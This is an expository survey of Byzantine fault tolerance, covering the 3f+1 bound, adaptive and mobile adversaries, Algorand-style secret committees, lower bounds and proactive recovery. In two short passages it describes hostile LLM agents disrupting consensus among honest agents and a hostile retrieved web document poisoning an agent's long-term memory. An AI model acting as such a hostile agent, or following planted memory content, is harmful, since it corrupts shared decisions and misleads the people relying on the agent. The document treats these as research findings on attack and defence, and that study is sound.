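# Mobile and Adaptive Byzantine Adversaries and the Proactive Recovery of Compromised Nodes

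## Byzantine faults and the limit on how many a system can bear

Byzantine fault tolerance is the ability of a group of computers to give correct service while some of them misbehave in arbitrary ways, whether through error or because an attacker controls them. Its best-known result is that a system ordinarily needs at least 3f + 1 machines to tolerate f misbehaving ones. Most of the classical theory assumes that the same machines misbehave throughout, but research on adaptive and mobile adversaries drops that assumption. An adaptive adversary chooses its targets while the system runs, and a mobile one can also leave a machine and take over another. The corresponding defence is proactive recovery, in which operators restore every machine on a schedule, whether or not anyone suspects it, so that the attacker repeatedly loses control of machines it has compromised.

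The problem of Byzantine faults came out of aircraft control. In the 1970s, NASA sponsored a project to build an ultra-reliable flight computer out of several processors, which needed a consistent view of the sensor readings (Wu, Yue and colleagues, 2024, *Half a Century of Distributed Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Consensus*). *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) gave the problem its lasting form, in which generals surrounding a city can communicate only by messenger and some of them are traitors. Unlike a machine that merely crashes, a traitor may send different messages to different generals. A Byzantine fault is a fault of this kind, with no restriction on how the faulty component behaves.

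### Four replicas, one of them faulty

A node is any participant in a distributed system, and a replica is a node that holds a copy of the same service as its peers. Take a payment service with four replicas, A, B, C and D. An account holds 100 dollars, and its owner sends two requests almost at once, one to pay the full amount to a shop (request X) and one to pay it to a friend (request Y). Whichever request comes first empties the account, so every replica has to process the two in the same order. The replicas vote on the order. Each sends its vote to the others and acts once it has three matching votes, including its own.

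Now suppose an attacker controls D, and A, B and C are honest, meaning they follow the protocol. A received X first and votes for it; B received Y first and votes for Y. D sends A a vote for X and sends B a vote for Y. The outcome depends on C, which sends the same vote to everyone. If C votes for X, A counts three votes for X (A, C and D), while B counts only two for Y (B and D). D's conflicting votes give A and B different counts but do not produce two winners.

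With C gone, three replicas remain and the same trick works. If two matching votes suffice, D can vote for X with A and for Y with B, and the service pays out the money twice. The operators could require all three votes, but then D can halt the service by sending nothing.

Even with four replicas, a vote can stall. If D stays silent, X has two votes and Y has one, and neither wins. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) deals with this by having one replica, the primary, propose the order. The others check the proposal and vote on it, and they replace the primary when progress stops. This protocol, PBFT, is the usual reference point for later work.

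### Where 3f + 1 comes from

The example contains both halves of the general argument, safety and liveness. Safety means the system never makes a wrong decision, such as deciding on different orders at two honest replicas. Liveness means it eventually decides something. A quorum is a set of nodes large enough that their matching votes settle a decision, and the problem is choosing its size.

Let n be the number of nodes, f the largest number of faulty ones the system has to bear, and q the size of a quorum. Two quorums have 2q places between them. Only n nodes exist to fill those places, so at least 2q − n nodes must sit in both quorums. Safety requires that the shared members cannot all be faulty:

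2q − n ≥ f + 1

Liveness pulls the other way. The f faulty nodes may never answer, so a quorum must not need more than the remaining nodes:

q ≤ n − f

Substituting the largest permitted quorum, q = n − f, into the safety condition gives n − 2f ≥ f + 1, or n ≥ 3f + 1. At the minimum, n = 3f + 1 and q = 2f + 1, so two quorums share at least 2(2f + 1) − (3f + 1) = f + 1 members. At most f of these are faulty, so at least one is honest and will not vote for two conflicting orders. The payment service above has f = 1, with four replicas, quorums of three, and an overlap of two. Adding a fifth or sixth replica would not let it tolerate a second fault, which requires seven replicas.

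Castro and Liskov (2002), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery*, derive the same number from the needs of storage. Because f replicas may never respond, a service must confirm a write once n − f replicas have stored the new value, and a later read may also reach only n − f. The two sets may share as few as n − 2f replicas, f of which may be faulty. That leaves n − 3f honest replicas to pass on the new value, and there must be at least one, so n must be at least 3f + 1. A client needs less evidence to accept a result than the replicas need to fix the order of requests. It waits for f + 1 matching replies, at least one of which must come from an honest replica.

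Lamport and his co-authors had already proved the bound without using quorums. They consider a commander and two lieutenants. Lieutenant 1 receives the order "attack" from the commander, and a report from Lieutenant 2 that the commander ordered "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is a traitor who misreports a loyal commander, or the commander is a traitor who sent two different orders. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases. He must attack if the commander is loyal, so he attacks in both. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2, if loyal and ordered to retreat, retreats. A traitorous commander can therefore make two loyal lieutenants act differently, and no procedure can prevent this. To extend the result to larger groups, Lamport and his co-authors let each of the three generals simulate up to m others. A method that allowed 3m generals to cope with m traitors would then allow three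 generals to cope with one.

Adding a fourth general makes agreement possible despite one traitor. Each of the three lieutenants passes the order he received to the other two, then follows the majority of the three values he holds. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant is a traitor, each loyal lieutenant holds two true values and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and hold the same three values, so they reach the same decision.

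This proof depends on traitors being able to misreport messages. If every general signs his orders and nobody can forge a signature, Lieutenant 2 can no longer invent an order. Lamport and his co-authors show that agreement then becomes possible with any number of traitors. Systems on most real networks still need 3f + 1 nodes, even with modern cryptography, because message delays on those networks have no reliable upper bound.

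### Timing

Message delays have a known upper bound in a synchronous system and no upper bound in an asynchronous one. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, defined an intermediate case, the partially synchronous system, in which delays have either a bound that nobody knows in advance or a known bound that holds only after some unknown time.

Signatures let a system tolerate f faults with fewer than 3f + 1 nodes only if communication is synchronous, because a node must be able to conclude, after a fixed wait, that a missing message will never come. When correct nodes' messages can be late, a node cannot distinguish a slow peer from a silent one and has to proceed on n − f answers, which is the step the quorum argument depends on. Dwork and colleagues proved that under partially synchronous communication the minimum is 3f + 1 with or without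 signatures. As Wu and colleagues recount, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that under full asynchrony no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement if even one node may crash, though randomized protocols can avoid this limit.

PBFT makes safety independent of timing and relies on timing only for liveness. An attacker who floods the network can stop the service for as long as the flood lasts, but cannot make it give a wrong answer. Castro and Liskov chose this design because delaying an honest node is generally easier than taking control of it. Some earlier systems excluded nodes that seemed too slow, so an attacker could get honest replicas removed by slowing them down.

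### What the bound leaves open

The inequality n ≥ 3f + 1 guarantees that a suitable protocol exists, but not that nodes following some other rule will agree. Experiments with AI agents built on large language models illustrate this. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, asked 15 honest agents to agree on an integer between 0 and 50 while hostile agents tried to keep them apart. With two hostile agents among 17, where the bound would allow five, the honest agents agreed in 0 to 80 percent of ten trials, depending on how random the model's output was. When a filter removed the two lowest and two highest proposals before each agent chose its next value, the honest agents agreed every time. The percentages should not carry much weight, because the model was small and the hostile agents only pushed towards the ends of the range, which the filter cuts off. *Can AI Agents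 Agree?* (2026) reports that a single Byzantine agent was enough to make agreement collapse in a similar experiment.

The bound also relies on the assumption that at most f replicas are faulty. The protocol does not enforce this limit, and the assumption is plausible only if replicas fail more or less independently. If all four replicas of the payment service run the same software with the same flaw, an attacker who can compromise one can probably compromise all four within hours. Castro and Liskov concede that replication brings little benefit when failures are strongly correlated. They recommend giving the replicas different administrators, locations and configurations, and different software where possible.

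### Faults over a lifetime and faults at a time

Even when failures are independent, the classical guarantee has a weakness that appears only over time. Dwork and colleagues define a processor as correct only if it always follows its protocol, so one that departs from it even briefly counts as faulty for the entire run. Castro and Liskov likewise state that PBFT without recovery tolerates at most f faulty replicas over the lifetime of the system. Their 1999 paper refers to replicas that are "simultaneously faulty", but the protocol it describes has no way to repair a replica. The set of faulty replicas can therefore only grow, so a limit on simultaneous faults is also a limit on the total over the system's lifetime.

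Suppose an attacker needs a month to break into each replica of the payment service. After the first month D is faulty, and the system works as designed. After the second month C is faulty too. A, C and D can then form a quorum for request X, and B, C and D can form one for request Y. The two quorums still overlap in two members, as the formula requires, but the attacker controls both. The attacker can also make a client accept a false result, because C and D can supply the two matching replies that the client waits for.

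A larger system delays the failure but does not prevent it. The table shows the month in which an attacker who compromises one replica a month exceeds the limit.

| Faults borne (f) | Replicas (3f + 1) | Quorum (2f + 1) | Smallest overlap (f + 1) | Limit exceeded in month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 31 | 21 | 11 | 11 |

Every additional month requires three more replicas. The operators also cannot count on noticing the early break-ins, because a faulty replica may appear to behave properly, as Castro and Liskov (2000) point out in *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System*. A patient attacker can therefore compromise replicas quietly and use them only when there are enough.

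They restore replicas periodically, whether or not a fault has been detected. The system can then tolerate any number of faults over its lifetime, provided that no more than f replicas become faulty within a window of vulnerability. They reduced this window to between 2 and 10 minutes with little effect on the speed of the service. Against an attacker who breaks into one replica a month, even restoring all four replicas weekly would be enough, if restoration really evicts the attacker and the next break-in takes another month. Some limit per window is still necessary because faulty replicas can destroy their copies of the data, and if too many fail before the first is restored, there may be no reliable copy left to restore from.

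The lifetime count is one of several assumptions about the attacker. *The threshold adversary* (2019) describes the traditional model as an adversary who can corrupt up to f of a static group of n nodes. Abraham (2019), in *The power of the adversary*, lists further choices that a protocol designer has to make, including adaptivity and mobility as separate items. A static adversary fixes its targets before the run, while an adaptive adversary watches the protocol first and picks the nodes that matter most. If an adaptive adversary can never release a node, it can still capture only f nodes over the whole run. With a mobile adversary, f limits the number of nodes it controls at any one time instead of the total over the run.

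Ostrovsky and Yung (1991) introduced mobile faults in *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks*, modeling them on the spread of a computer virus or worm. Their attacker can control up to a constant fraction of the machines in any single round, and may have controlled every machine at some point by the end. But they make the strong assumption that the defenders can detect infected machines as fast as the attacker infects new ones. A node the attacker has just left may still hold corrupted data, which is why some mobile models need more than 3f + 1 nodes.

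The difference between the two ways of counting matters for AI agents because they, too, can go wrong after being checked. They keep memories and receive updates. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a hostile document retrieved during a routine web search can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and alter its behaviour in an unrelated session weeks later. A group with at most f faulty agents on the day of testing may therefore have more than f a month later. Anand and Pappas, by contrast, fixed which agents were hostile before each run.

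## Adversaries that choose their targets while the protocol runs

Unlike the static attacker in Anand and Pappas's experiment, an adaptive adversary takes over its nodes one by one during the run. A strongly adaptive adversary can also withdraw a message that a node sent just before the takeover. *Communication Complexity of Byzantine Agreement, Revisited* (Abraham, Chan and colleagues, 2018) calls this power after-the-fact removal, and gives the example of an attacker who controls the routers that carry the nodes' outgoing traffic. Papers differ in how they use the term "strongly adaptive". In *Secret Quorums* (2024), for instance, it means only that the attacker can corrupt any node instantly, but here it always includes removal.

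Adaptive adversaries also differ in what they can see before choosing a target. If honest nodes have private channels, the adversary reads only the messages that reach nodes it already controls. In the full-information model, it reads every message and every node's internal state, including past but not future coin flips. A rushing adversary also sees the honest nodes' messages for the current round before it acts. It might use a message received by one of its nodes to work out which honest node is about to react, and capture that node first.

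Adaptivity matters only when a protocol uses randomness. Dufoulon and Pandurangan (2025) point out in *Improved Byzantine Agreement under an Adaptive Adversary* that a deterministic protocol's starting point determines everything that follows, so an attacker can plan every capture in advance. The quorum argument for 3f + 1 similarly holds against an adaptive adversary because it doesn't depend on which f nodes are faulty. Adaptivity becomes a problem in large systems, which use lotteries to reduce the number of messages.

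### A committee of 40

If 1,000 nodes each send a vote to all the others, one round of voting takes 999,000 messages. If a lottery picks 40 nodes and only those vote, the number falls to about 40,000. A committee of 40 can tolerate 13 faulty members, since 3 × 13 + 1 = 40, but not 14.

Suppose the attacker can corrupt 200 of the 1,000 nodes and the lottery result is public. A static attacker has to choose its 200 before the draw. The chance that exactly k of them land on the committee is

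P(k) = C(200, k) × C(800, 40 − k) / C(1000, 40)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The average is 8. Adding up the terms from k = 14 to k = 40 gives 0.017, or about one draw in 58. That is too high for a system that draws committees all day, but a larger committee soon brings it down. With 100 members, of whom 34 would have to be faulty, the chance is about one in 2,700. Abraham and colleagues note that the error falls exponentially as the committee grows.

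An adaptive attacker waits until the committee is drawn before choosing which nodes to capture. With a budget of 200 captures, it can break a 40-member committee by capturing 14 members, which uses 7 percent of the budget, or control all 40 with 20 percent. Enlarging the committee hardly helps against this attacker, because a public committee needs 601 members to survive 200 captures, and at that size it saves only about 40 percent of the messages.

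### Hiding the committee

*Algorand* (Chen and Micali, 2016) presents a public payment ledger designed for an attacker who can corrupt any user at any moment but cannot recall a message already sent. The ledger's first defense is to keep the committee secret, using a verifiable random function that only the holder of a secret key can compute. For each input, the function gives one unpredictable output and a proof that anyone can check with the matching public key. Before each step of the protocol, every node applies its function to the round, the step and a public seed. In the example, a node is on the committee if its output falls in the lowest 4 percent of the range, which gives 40 members on average. Nobody else knows that the node is a member until it sends its vote with the proof attached. Until then, the attacker has to guess, as a static attacker would, and its 200 captures hit 8 members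 on average.

The seed needs protection too. If the lottery used the latest block of payments as its seed, an attacker could try slightly different payments until the next draw favored it. Chen and Micali estimate that control of one user in a thousand would then be enough to make every leader malicious. They therefore maintain a separate seed that the attacker can neither predict nor influence.

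Committee members reveal themselves when they vote. The attacker can capture a member immediately, but the vote is already spreading through the network. Because agreement takes several steps, a committee that stayed in office would be fully exposed after its first vote. Algorand therefore replaces the members after every step, and a recent formal model of the protocol, *Formal Modeling and Verification of the Algorand Consensus Protocol in CADP* (2025), likewise has an independently selected committee for each step. This is possible because of a property that Chen and Micali call player replaceability, meaning that the protocol must work even though no member hands any private state to a successor. In the example, an attacker who captures every speaker uses up its budget in about five steps. Targeting speakers gains it nothing, because past members are no more likely than anyone else to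 win a later draw.

### Erasing the key

Even with secrecy and replacement, an attacker can exploit members who have already voted in the current step. Suppose a decision needs 27 votes, two-thirds of 40, and 27 members have just voted for request X from the payment service. The attacker captures those 27 and makes them vote for request Y as well. Their proofs of membership are still valid because they are tied to the step, not to the content of the vote. Both X and Y now have enough votes, and the attacker has captured 27 of the 200 nodes.

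Algorand addresses this problem with single-use keys. A member signs its vote with a key made for that step alone and then destroys the key, so a captured member can no longer sign for that step. If the member sends the vote before erasing the key, the attacker can capture it in between, and Abraham and colleagues observe that protocols of this kind have to assume that this does not happen. A member that signs, erases the key and only then sends the vote avoids the problem, provided that the erasure removes every copy of the key.

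Old signing keys stay dangerous long after the step they were used in. In *Pixel*, the Algorand Foundation describes an attacker who corrupts committee members after they have certified a block and uses their keys to certify a different one. *Another Look at ALGORAND* (2019) objects that users gain nothing by destroying a key and could keep it to sell to an attacker later. This objection has some force, since no other node can check that a key is gone. In *A Lower Bound for Byzantine Agreement and Consensus for Adaptive Adversaries*, Dryja, Liu and Narula (2020) count memory erasure among the strong extra assumptions behind protocols in which only a few nodes send messages.

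Abraham and colleagues avoid the need for it by holding a separate lottery for each possible vote, so a node that may vote for X is no more likely than any other to be allowed to vote for Y. Corrupting X's voters therefore gives the attacker no special advantage. In the example, the 800 honest nodes enter one lottery each and the 200 corrupt nodes enter both, making 1,200 entries. Each entry has a 4 percent chance of winning, so they produce 48 valid votes on average, while certifying both X and Y takes 54. That margin is too small to rely on with such a small committee, but the chance of a double decision falls exponentially as the committee grows.

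### Electing random numbers

An earlier protocol avoids giving power to a small set of nodes. In *Breaking the O(n^2) Bit Barrier*, King and Saia (2010) start from a tournament in which small groups of processors hold elections and the winners move up a tree. They elect arrays of random numbers instead of processors, because an adaptive attacker would wait and capture the winning processors. Each processor generates one array at the start and splits it by secret sharing, which divides a value into pieces so that only a large enough set of them reveals it. When an array wins an election, its holders divide their pieces into smaller pieces, pass these to a larger group higher up the tree, and erase their own. As an array moves up, the attacker must therefore capture more processors to read or destroy it. The surviving arrays supply the shared random bits that the processors use to reach agreement.

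With this method, the number of bits each processor sends grows as √n, up to logarithmic factors. The total therefore grows as n^1.5, where ordinary protocols need at least n². The running time is polylogarithmic in n, growing as a power of log n. King and Saia assume a synchronous network, private channels between all pairs of processors, and an attacker that controls less than a third of the processors by some fixed margin. They also allow a small probability of failure.

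### When the attacker can take messages back

None of these defences fully works against a strongly adaptive attacker. A secretly chosen member reveals itself when it votes, and this attacker can still delete the vote before it arrives. Replacing the member afterwards does not restore the vote. Key erasure and separate lotteries still prevent a second, contradictory vote, but they do not stop the attacker from deleting the first.

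In the example, the attacker can silence 14 members in a step and leave 26 votes, one short of a decision. It can do this for at least 14 steps. It can also delete only the copies of votes addressed to one victim. The victim normally receives about 40 votes per step, so 200 captures isolate it for five steps while the rest of the network continues and reaches a decision. If all 1,000 nodes voted, at least 800 votes would reach the victim in every step.

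Abraham and colleagues used this isolation attack to prove a lower bound on communication. In Byzantine broadcast, one sender announces a value to everyone. If a protocol achieves this with probability 3/4 + ε against a strongly adaptive adversary, its honest nodes must send at least (εf)² messages on average. The proof compares two attacks on a group V of f/2 nodes, chosen so that each node would output 0 at most half the time if it received no messages. The sender is honest and announces 0.

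- The attacker corrupts all of V. Its members send nothing to each other and ignore the first f/2 messages that each receives from outside.
- The attacker leaves one random member p of V honest. It captures every outside node that sends p one of its first f/2 messages, and deletes those messages.

The honest nodes outside V receive the same messages in both cases, so they should output 0 in both. If the protocol sends few messages, p would probably have received no more than f/2 of them. Under the second attack p then receives nothing, and at least half the time it fails to output 0. The attacker captures at most f/2 nodes inside V and f/2 outside, which is within its limit.

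The bound holds even if the protocol uses proof-of-work and corrupted nodes only drop messages. For f = 200 and a protocol that never fails, it requires only 2,500 messages, but when the attacker can corrupt a fixed share of the nodes, the required number grows with the square of n. Against an attacker without the power of removal, Abraham and colleagues give a synchronous protocol that tolerates almost n/2 adaptive corruptions and finishes in a constant expected number of rounds with far fewer messages. It needs a trusted setup in which every node learns the others' public keys. They also show that some setup is necessary if only a few nodes are to send messages.

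In an asynchronous network, the attacker can already remove messages because it controls delays. It can capture a sender and never deliver the message. *Validated Asynchronous Byzantine Agreement with Optimal Resilience* (2018) uses this to extend the quadratic bound to ordinary adaptive adversaries. *From Few to Many Faults* (2025) shows more broadly that asynchronous protocols that terminate with probability one need on the order of f² messages, even against a static adversary and even in runs where no node misbehaves.

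### How many rounds agreement takes

Protocols that rely on secret keys fail in the full-information model, where the attacker can read the keys, and protocols that work without secrets are slower. Efron (2026), in *Settling The Round Complexity of Byzantine Agreement Against a Full-Information, Adaptive Adversary*, attributes the recent interest in this model to quantum computers and side-channel attacks, which threaten the cryptography that other protocols use.

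*Tight lower bound for randomized synchronous consensus* (Bar-Joseph and Ben-Or, 1998) proves that agreement takes on the order of f/√(n log n) expected rounds against an adaptive, full-information attacker that can only crash nodes, up to f of them, and that no protocol can do better. The intuition is that when n nodes each flip a coin, the numbers of heads and tails usually differ by around √n. By crashing about √(n log n) nodes after seeing the flips, the attacker can keep the outcome open for another round, and it can repeat this until it has crashed f nodes.

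Chor and Coan's 1985 protocol, which takes about f/log n rounds, was the best for four decades against attackers who can make nodes lie. Dufoulon and Pandurangan improved on it for smaller f. Their protocol tolerates any f below n/3 and, with high probability, finishes within the smaller of f² log n/n and f/log n rounds, up to a constant factor. It relies on a common coin, a random bit that is the same for all honest nodes, which lets a divided network settle on one side by chance. A group of s nodes makes the coin by flipping individually and taking the majority. An attacker with no more than ½√s nodes in the group cannot reliably spoil the result, because the honest nodes' flips often favor one side by more than that.

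A rough count shows where f²/n comes from. If the n nodes are divided into groups of s and each group supplies one coin, there are n/s coins, and the attacker can spoil at most about 2f/√s of them. Some coins survive if s is somewhat below n²/(4f²), so there must be slightly more than 4f²/n groups.

Dufoulon and Pandurangan conjectured that their protocol was optimal up to logarithmic factors. Efron's lower bound of f²/(n log n) expected rounds, up to a constant, would confirm this. His attacker exploits the fact that a corrupted node, unlike a crashed one, keeps working for the attacker in every later round without using more of the corruption budget. Efron first shows that for any number of rounds R, some schedule of at most R crashes leaves the protocol unfinished after about R rounds with probability p. This p may be tiny, but log(1/p) is at most about R log n. He then shows that an attacker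 can force an event of probability p by corrupting about √(n log(1/p)) nodes on average. Setting √(n R log n) equal to the budget f and solving for R gives f²/(n log n).

The table compares the bounds for two sizes of attack, leaving out constant factors.

| Result | Rounds | f = n^0.75 | f = n/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound, Bar-Joseph and Ben-Or | f/√(n log n) | n^0.25/√(log n) | √(n/log n) |
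| Lower bound, Efron | f²/(n log n) | n^0.5/log n | n/log n |
| Protocol, Chor and Coan | f/log n | n^0.75/log n | n/log n |
| Protocol, Dufoulon and Pandurangan | smaller of f² log n/n and f/log n | n^0.5 × log n | n/log n |

When an adaptive attacker can take a quarter of the nodes, Efron's bound matches the number of rounds both protocols need. Randomness then reduces the number of rounds by only a logarithmic factor compared with deterministic protocols, which need f + 1. Against a static attacker of the same size, a randomized protocol needs only about log n rounds. For 1,000 nodes, ignoring constants, a randomized protocol needs 10 rounds against a static attacker and 100 against an adaptive one.

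Efron's proof deserves some caution for now. The paper dates from July 2026, and he discloses that ChatGPT wrote the first draft of the lemma about forcing rare events after about two hours of computation. He edited the proof and takes full responsibility for it. Bar-Joseph and Ben-Or's weaker bound does not depend on Efron's proof.

These delays come from combining adaptivity with full information. Some protocols withstand adaptive corruption and finish in a constant or nearly constant expected number of rounds, provided the attacker cannot see the internal state of honest nodes and either the channels are private or the attacker cannot break the cryptography.

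### A budget that only runs down

In all of these models, a captured node stays captured. Efron states this rule explicitly, and both he and Abraham et al. guarantee agreement only among nodes that remain honest to the end of the run. An attacker limited to 200 captures who uses 40 on a committee has 160 left, and after using all 200 can act only through the nodes it already holds.

These models describe a protocol that runs for seconds or minutes reasonably well. They don't allow for what happens over years of service, when operators clean machines and attackers abandon some to concentrate on others.

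## Faults that move from node to node, and how many nodes they require

When a mobile adversary leaves a node, it can corrupt another one instead. Ostrovsky and Yung give the adversary unlimited computing power and limit it only to a constant fraction of the machines in each round. They still made both local and network-wide computations robust against it, though this multiplies the amount of computation by a polynomial factor.

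Later research examined exactly how large the fraction can be. The answer depends heavily on what a node does just after the attacker leaves it. Suppose the attacker moves from replica D of the payment service to replica C. D runs the right program again, but the attacker may have changed the account balance in its memory from 100 dollars to 10,000. The literature calls D a cured node, even though its state may still be corrupt. If D votes using the altered balance, the service can receive two wrong votes in a round when the attacker controls only one replica.

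### The round after the attacker leaves

Most of this research assumes synchronous rounds with three steps. Every node sends its messages, receives those of the others, and computes its new state. A node is faulty while the attacker controls it, cured in the round after the attacker leaves, and correct otherwise. If all f faults move at once, the next round has f faulty nodes and f cured ones. Bonnet, Défago and colleagues (2014), in *Tight Bound on Mobile Byzantine Agreement*, compare their own model of this situation with three earlier ones:

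- In Garay's model (1994), a cured node knows that the attacker has just left. It stays silent for one round and repairs its state from the messages of the others.
- In the model of Bonnet and colleagues, a cured node does not know. It runs the right program on corrupt data, so it may send a wrong value, but it sends the same value to everyone.
- In the model of Sasaki and colleagues (2013), a cured node does not know either, and the attacker may have left messages in its outgoing queue. The node can therefore send different wrong values to different nodes for one more round.
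- In the model of Buhrman, Garay and Hoepman (1995), a fault travels with the protocol's own messages, as a virus might. It moves between the sending and receiving steps, which gives the node it left the rest of the round to repair itself. No node is in a cured state when it next has to send.

Bonnet and colleagues object that Garay's model favors the defenders by assuming, without justification, that a node can detect the attacker's departure instantly and accurately. The objection is fair for a node that has to detect an intruder by itself, but weaker when operators restore nodes on a schedule, because a node that has just restarted can treat its old state as suspect whether or not anyone attacked it. Bonnet and colleagues also consider the model of Sasaki and colleagues too generous to the attacker, because each fault in that model does the damage of two.

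### Counting faulty and cured nodes together

The four models are easiest to compare on approximate agreement. In this task, nodes start with real numbers, such as temperature readings or clock times, and must end up within a small distance ε of each other without leaving the range of the honest starting values. The usual method is trimmed averaging. In each round, every node broadcasts its value, discards some of the highest and lowest values it receives, and averages some or all of the rest.

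Bonomi, Del Pozzo and colleagues (2016), in *Approximate Agreement under Mobile Byzantine Faults*, worked out how many nodes this takes by translating each mobile model into an older one with three kinds of static fault. An asymmetric fault can look different to different nodes, which makes it the classical Byzantine fault. A symmetric fault looks the same to everyone. A self-evident fault, such as a missing message in a synchronous system, is one that every honest node recognizes immediately. Kieckhafer and Azadmanesh had already proved that trimmed averaging works if

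n > 3a + 2s + b

where a, s and b are the numbers of asymmetric, symmetric and self-evident faults.

Nodes ignore the b self-evident faults, which leaves n − b values. All the other wrong values may lie at the same end of the range, so a node has to discard a + s values at each end. For anything to remain, n − b must exceed 2a + 2s. The remaining a in the bound is needed because asymmetric faults can make the lists of two honest nodes differ in a places. With a more values, the ranges that the two nodes keep after trimming must overlap. If each node then moves to the midpoint of its range, the distance between any two of them is at most half the previous spread of the honest values.

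The nodes that the attacker currently controls count as asymmetric in all four models, so a is at least f. The models differ only in how they classify the cured nodes, of which there are also up to f.

| Model | What a cured node sends | Cured node counts as | Bound | Nodes for f = 1 | Nodes for f = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buhrman and colleagues | No cured node at the sending step | – | n > 3f | 4 | 7 |
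| Garay | Nothing | Self-evident | n > 4f | 5 | 9 |
| Bonnet and colleagues | The same wrong value to all | Symmetric | n > 5f | 6 | 11 |
| Sasaki and colleagues | Whatever the attacker queued | Asymmetric | n > 6f | 7 | 13 |

Suppose a system in Garay's model has five thermometers and f = 1. Three are correct and read 18, 20 and 22 degrees, one is cured and silent, and one is faulty. The faulty one sends 0 to the first thermometer and 100 to the second. Each thermometer discards the lowest and highest values and averages the rest. The first keeps 18 and 20 and gets 19, while the second keeps 20 and 22 and gets 21, so the spread falls from 4 degrees to 2. The cured thermometer receives the same three correct readings and also ends up between 19 and 21, so it has recovered before the attacker moves again.

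With only four thermometers, two are correct, and they read 18 and 22. The first receives 0, 18 and 22 and keeps 18. The second receives 18, 22 and 100 and keeps 22, so the two are as far apart after the round as before.

### Why four nodes are too few, and how memory helps

Bonomi and colleagues prove, by comparing three runs, that no other rule for combining one round's values would have done better. In the slightly adapted version below, the faulty node changes from run to run so that the senders match as well as the values. The four nodes are P, Q, R and S, and Q is cured and silent in every run.

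- In run 1, P and R are correct and start with 0. S is faulty and sends 1. R has to choose 0, because the honest values include nothing else.
- In run 2, P and S are correct and start with 1. R is faulty and sends 0. S has to choose 1.
- In run 3, R starts with 0 and S starts with 1, and both are correct. P is faulty and sends 0 to R and 1 to S.

In run 3, R holds a 0 from itself, a 0 from P and a 1 from S, as in run 1, so it chooses 0. S holds the same values as in run 2, so it chooses 1. The two correct nodes still disagree, as they did at the start. Replacing each of the four nodes with a group of f nodes extends the argument to n = 4f.

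The argument's weakness is that it covers only a single round. Bonomi and colleagues state the result for every algorithm, but Tseng (2017) points out in *An Improved Approximate Consensus Algorithm in the Presence of Mobile Faults* that it applies only to algorithms without memory, in which a node carries only its current value from one round to the next. He gives an algorithm with memory that needs only ⌈7f/2⌉ + 1 nodes, where the brackets mean rounding up. That is 8 nodes instead of 9 for f = 2, and 36 instead of 41 for f = 10.

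Tseng's algorithm works in pairs of rounds. In the first round, nodes exchange their values. In the second, each node forwards the full list of values it received, except that a node that has just been cured sends an empty message, which Tseng calls a confession. A node accepts a first-round value only if its sender has not confessed and at least n − f nodes have either repeated the value or confessed. The more gaps a node's final list has, the fewer values it trims, because many of the gaps come from faults that can no longer do harm.

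An attacker that moves all its faults between the two rounds loses the false values it has just sent. If it leaves them all in place, it cannot get two versions of the same value accepted. It can still introduce a few conflicting values by moving some faults and leaving others, so the algorithm needs more than 3f + 1 nodes when f is 2 or more. Tseng proves that, for such f, any algorithm that updates its value every two rounds and remembers only the previous round needs at least ⌈7f/2⌉ + 1 nodes. His paper leaves open whether a longer memory would reduce the number further.

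### Exact agreement

When the nodes must agree on one identical value, the known bounds are the same as those in the table. Bonnet and colleagues report that n > 3f is necessary and sufficient in the model of Buhrman and colleagues, as is n > 6f in that of Sasaki and colleagues. They prove that n > 5f is necessary and sufficient in their own model. Garay's first protocol for his model needed n > 6f, and Banu and colleagues reduced this to n > 4f in 2012. Bonnet and colleagues list as an open question whether fewer nodes could be enough in Garay's model. Tseng's algorithm does not answer this question because it achieves only approximate agreement.

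The proof that five nodes are too few in the model of Bonnet and colleagues is stronger than the one-round argument above, because it covers runs of any length. With the nodes labelled A to E, the first run has C, D and E start with 0 while the fault alternates between A and B. The attacker makes the node it controls behave like an honest node that started with 1, and sets the node's memory to match before leaving. The cured node then runs the correct program on that memory and sends what such an honest node would send. In the second run, A, B and E start with 1 while the fault alternates between C and D, and the attacker makes them imitate nodes that started with 0 in the same way.

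In the third run, A and B start with 1, C and D start with 0, and all four stay honest throughout. The attacker stays on E and makes it behave towards A and B as in the second run, and towards C and D as in the first. C and D receive the same messages as in the first run, so they decide 0. A and B likewise receive the same messages as in the second run, so they decide 1. Remembering earlier rounds does not help the nodes, because the messages each pair receives match those of the earlier run in every round.

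Besides enough nodes, exact agreement requires at least one node to stay uncorrupted for a number of rounds proportional to n. The algorithm of Bonnet and colleagues runs for n phases of three rounds each, or 33 rounds with 11 nodes, and each phase has a different node as coordinator. Once a coordinator stays correct for a whole phase, all non-faulty nodes finish that phase with the same value, and later faulty coordinators cannot undo this. The attacker may still corrupt every node over the life of the system, as Ostrovsky and Yung allow, provided that at least one node stays uncorrupted until the decision is complete.

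Even then, the nodes must keep communicating. In every later round, each node broadcasts the decided value and adopts whichever value it receives at least n − 2f times. With 11 nodes and f = 2, at least seven nodes always send the correct value, and at most four faulty or cured nodes send a wrong one. If the nodes stopped this exchange, an attacker taking two new nodes per round could corrupt all 11 copies of the decision in six rounds.

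The condition that one node must be left alone goes back to Santoro and Widmayer, who showed that a single crash moving from node to node can keep a deterministic protocol from ever finishing, even in a synchronous network. A protocol with one leader at a time, like PBFT, is vulnerable because the attacker can crash each leader as soon as it takes over.

*Beyond Leaderless* (Abraham, Alpturer and colleagues, 2026) uses randomness to defeat this attack. If the attacker can keep c nodes crashed at a time, the protocol appoints c + 1 leaders for each view, which lasts three times the maximum message delay. Every leader broadcasts a proposal, and each replica votes for the set of proposals it has received. The votes also carry shares of a random ranking of the leaders, which nobody can compute until enough replicas have voted. Each vote then counts for the proposal in its set from the highest-ranked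 leader.

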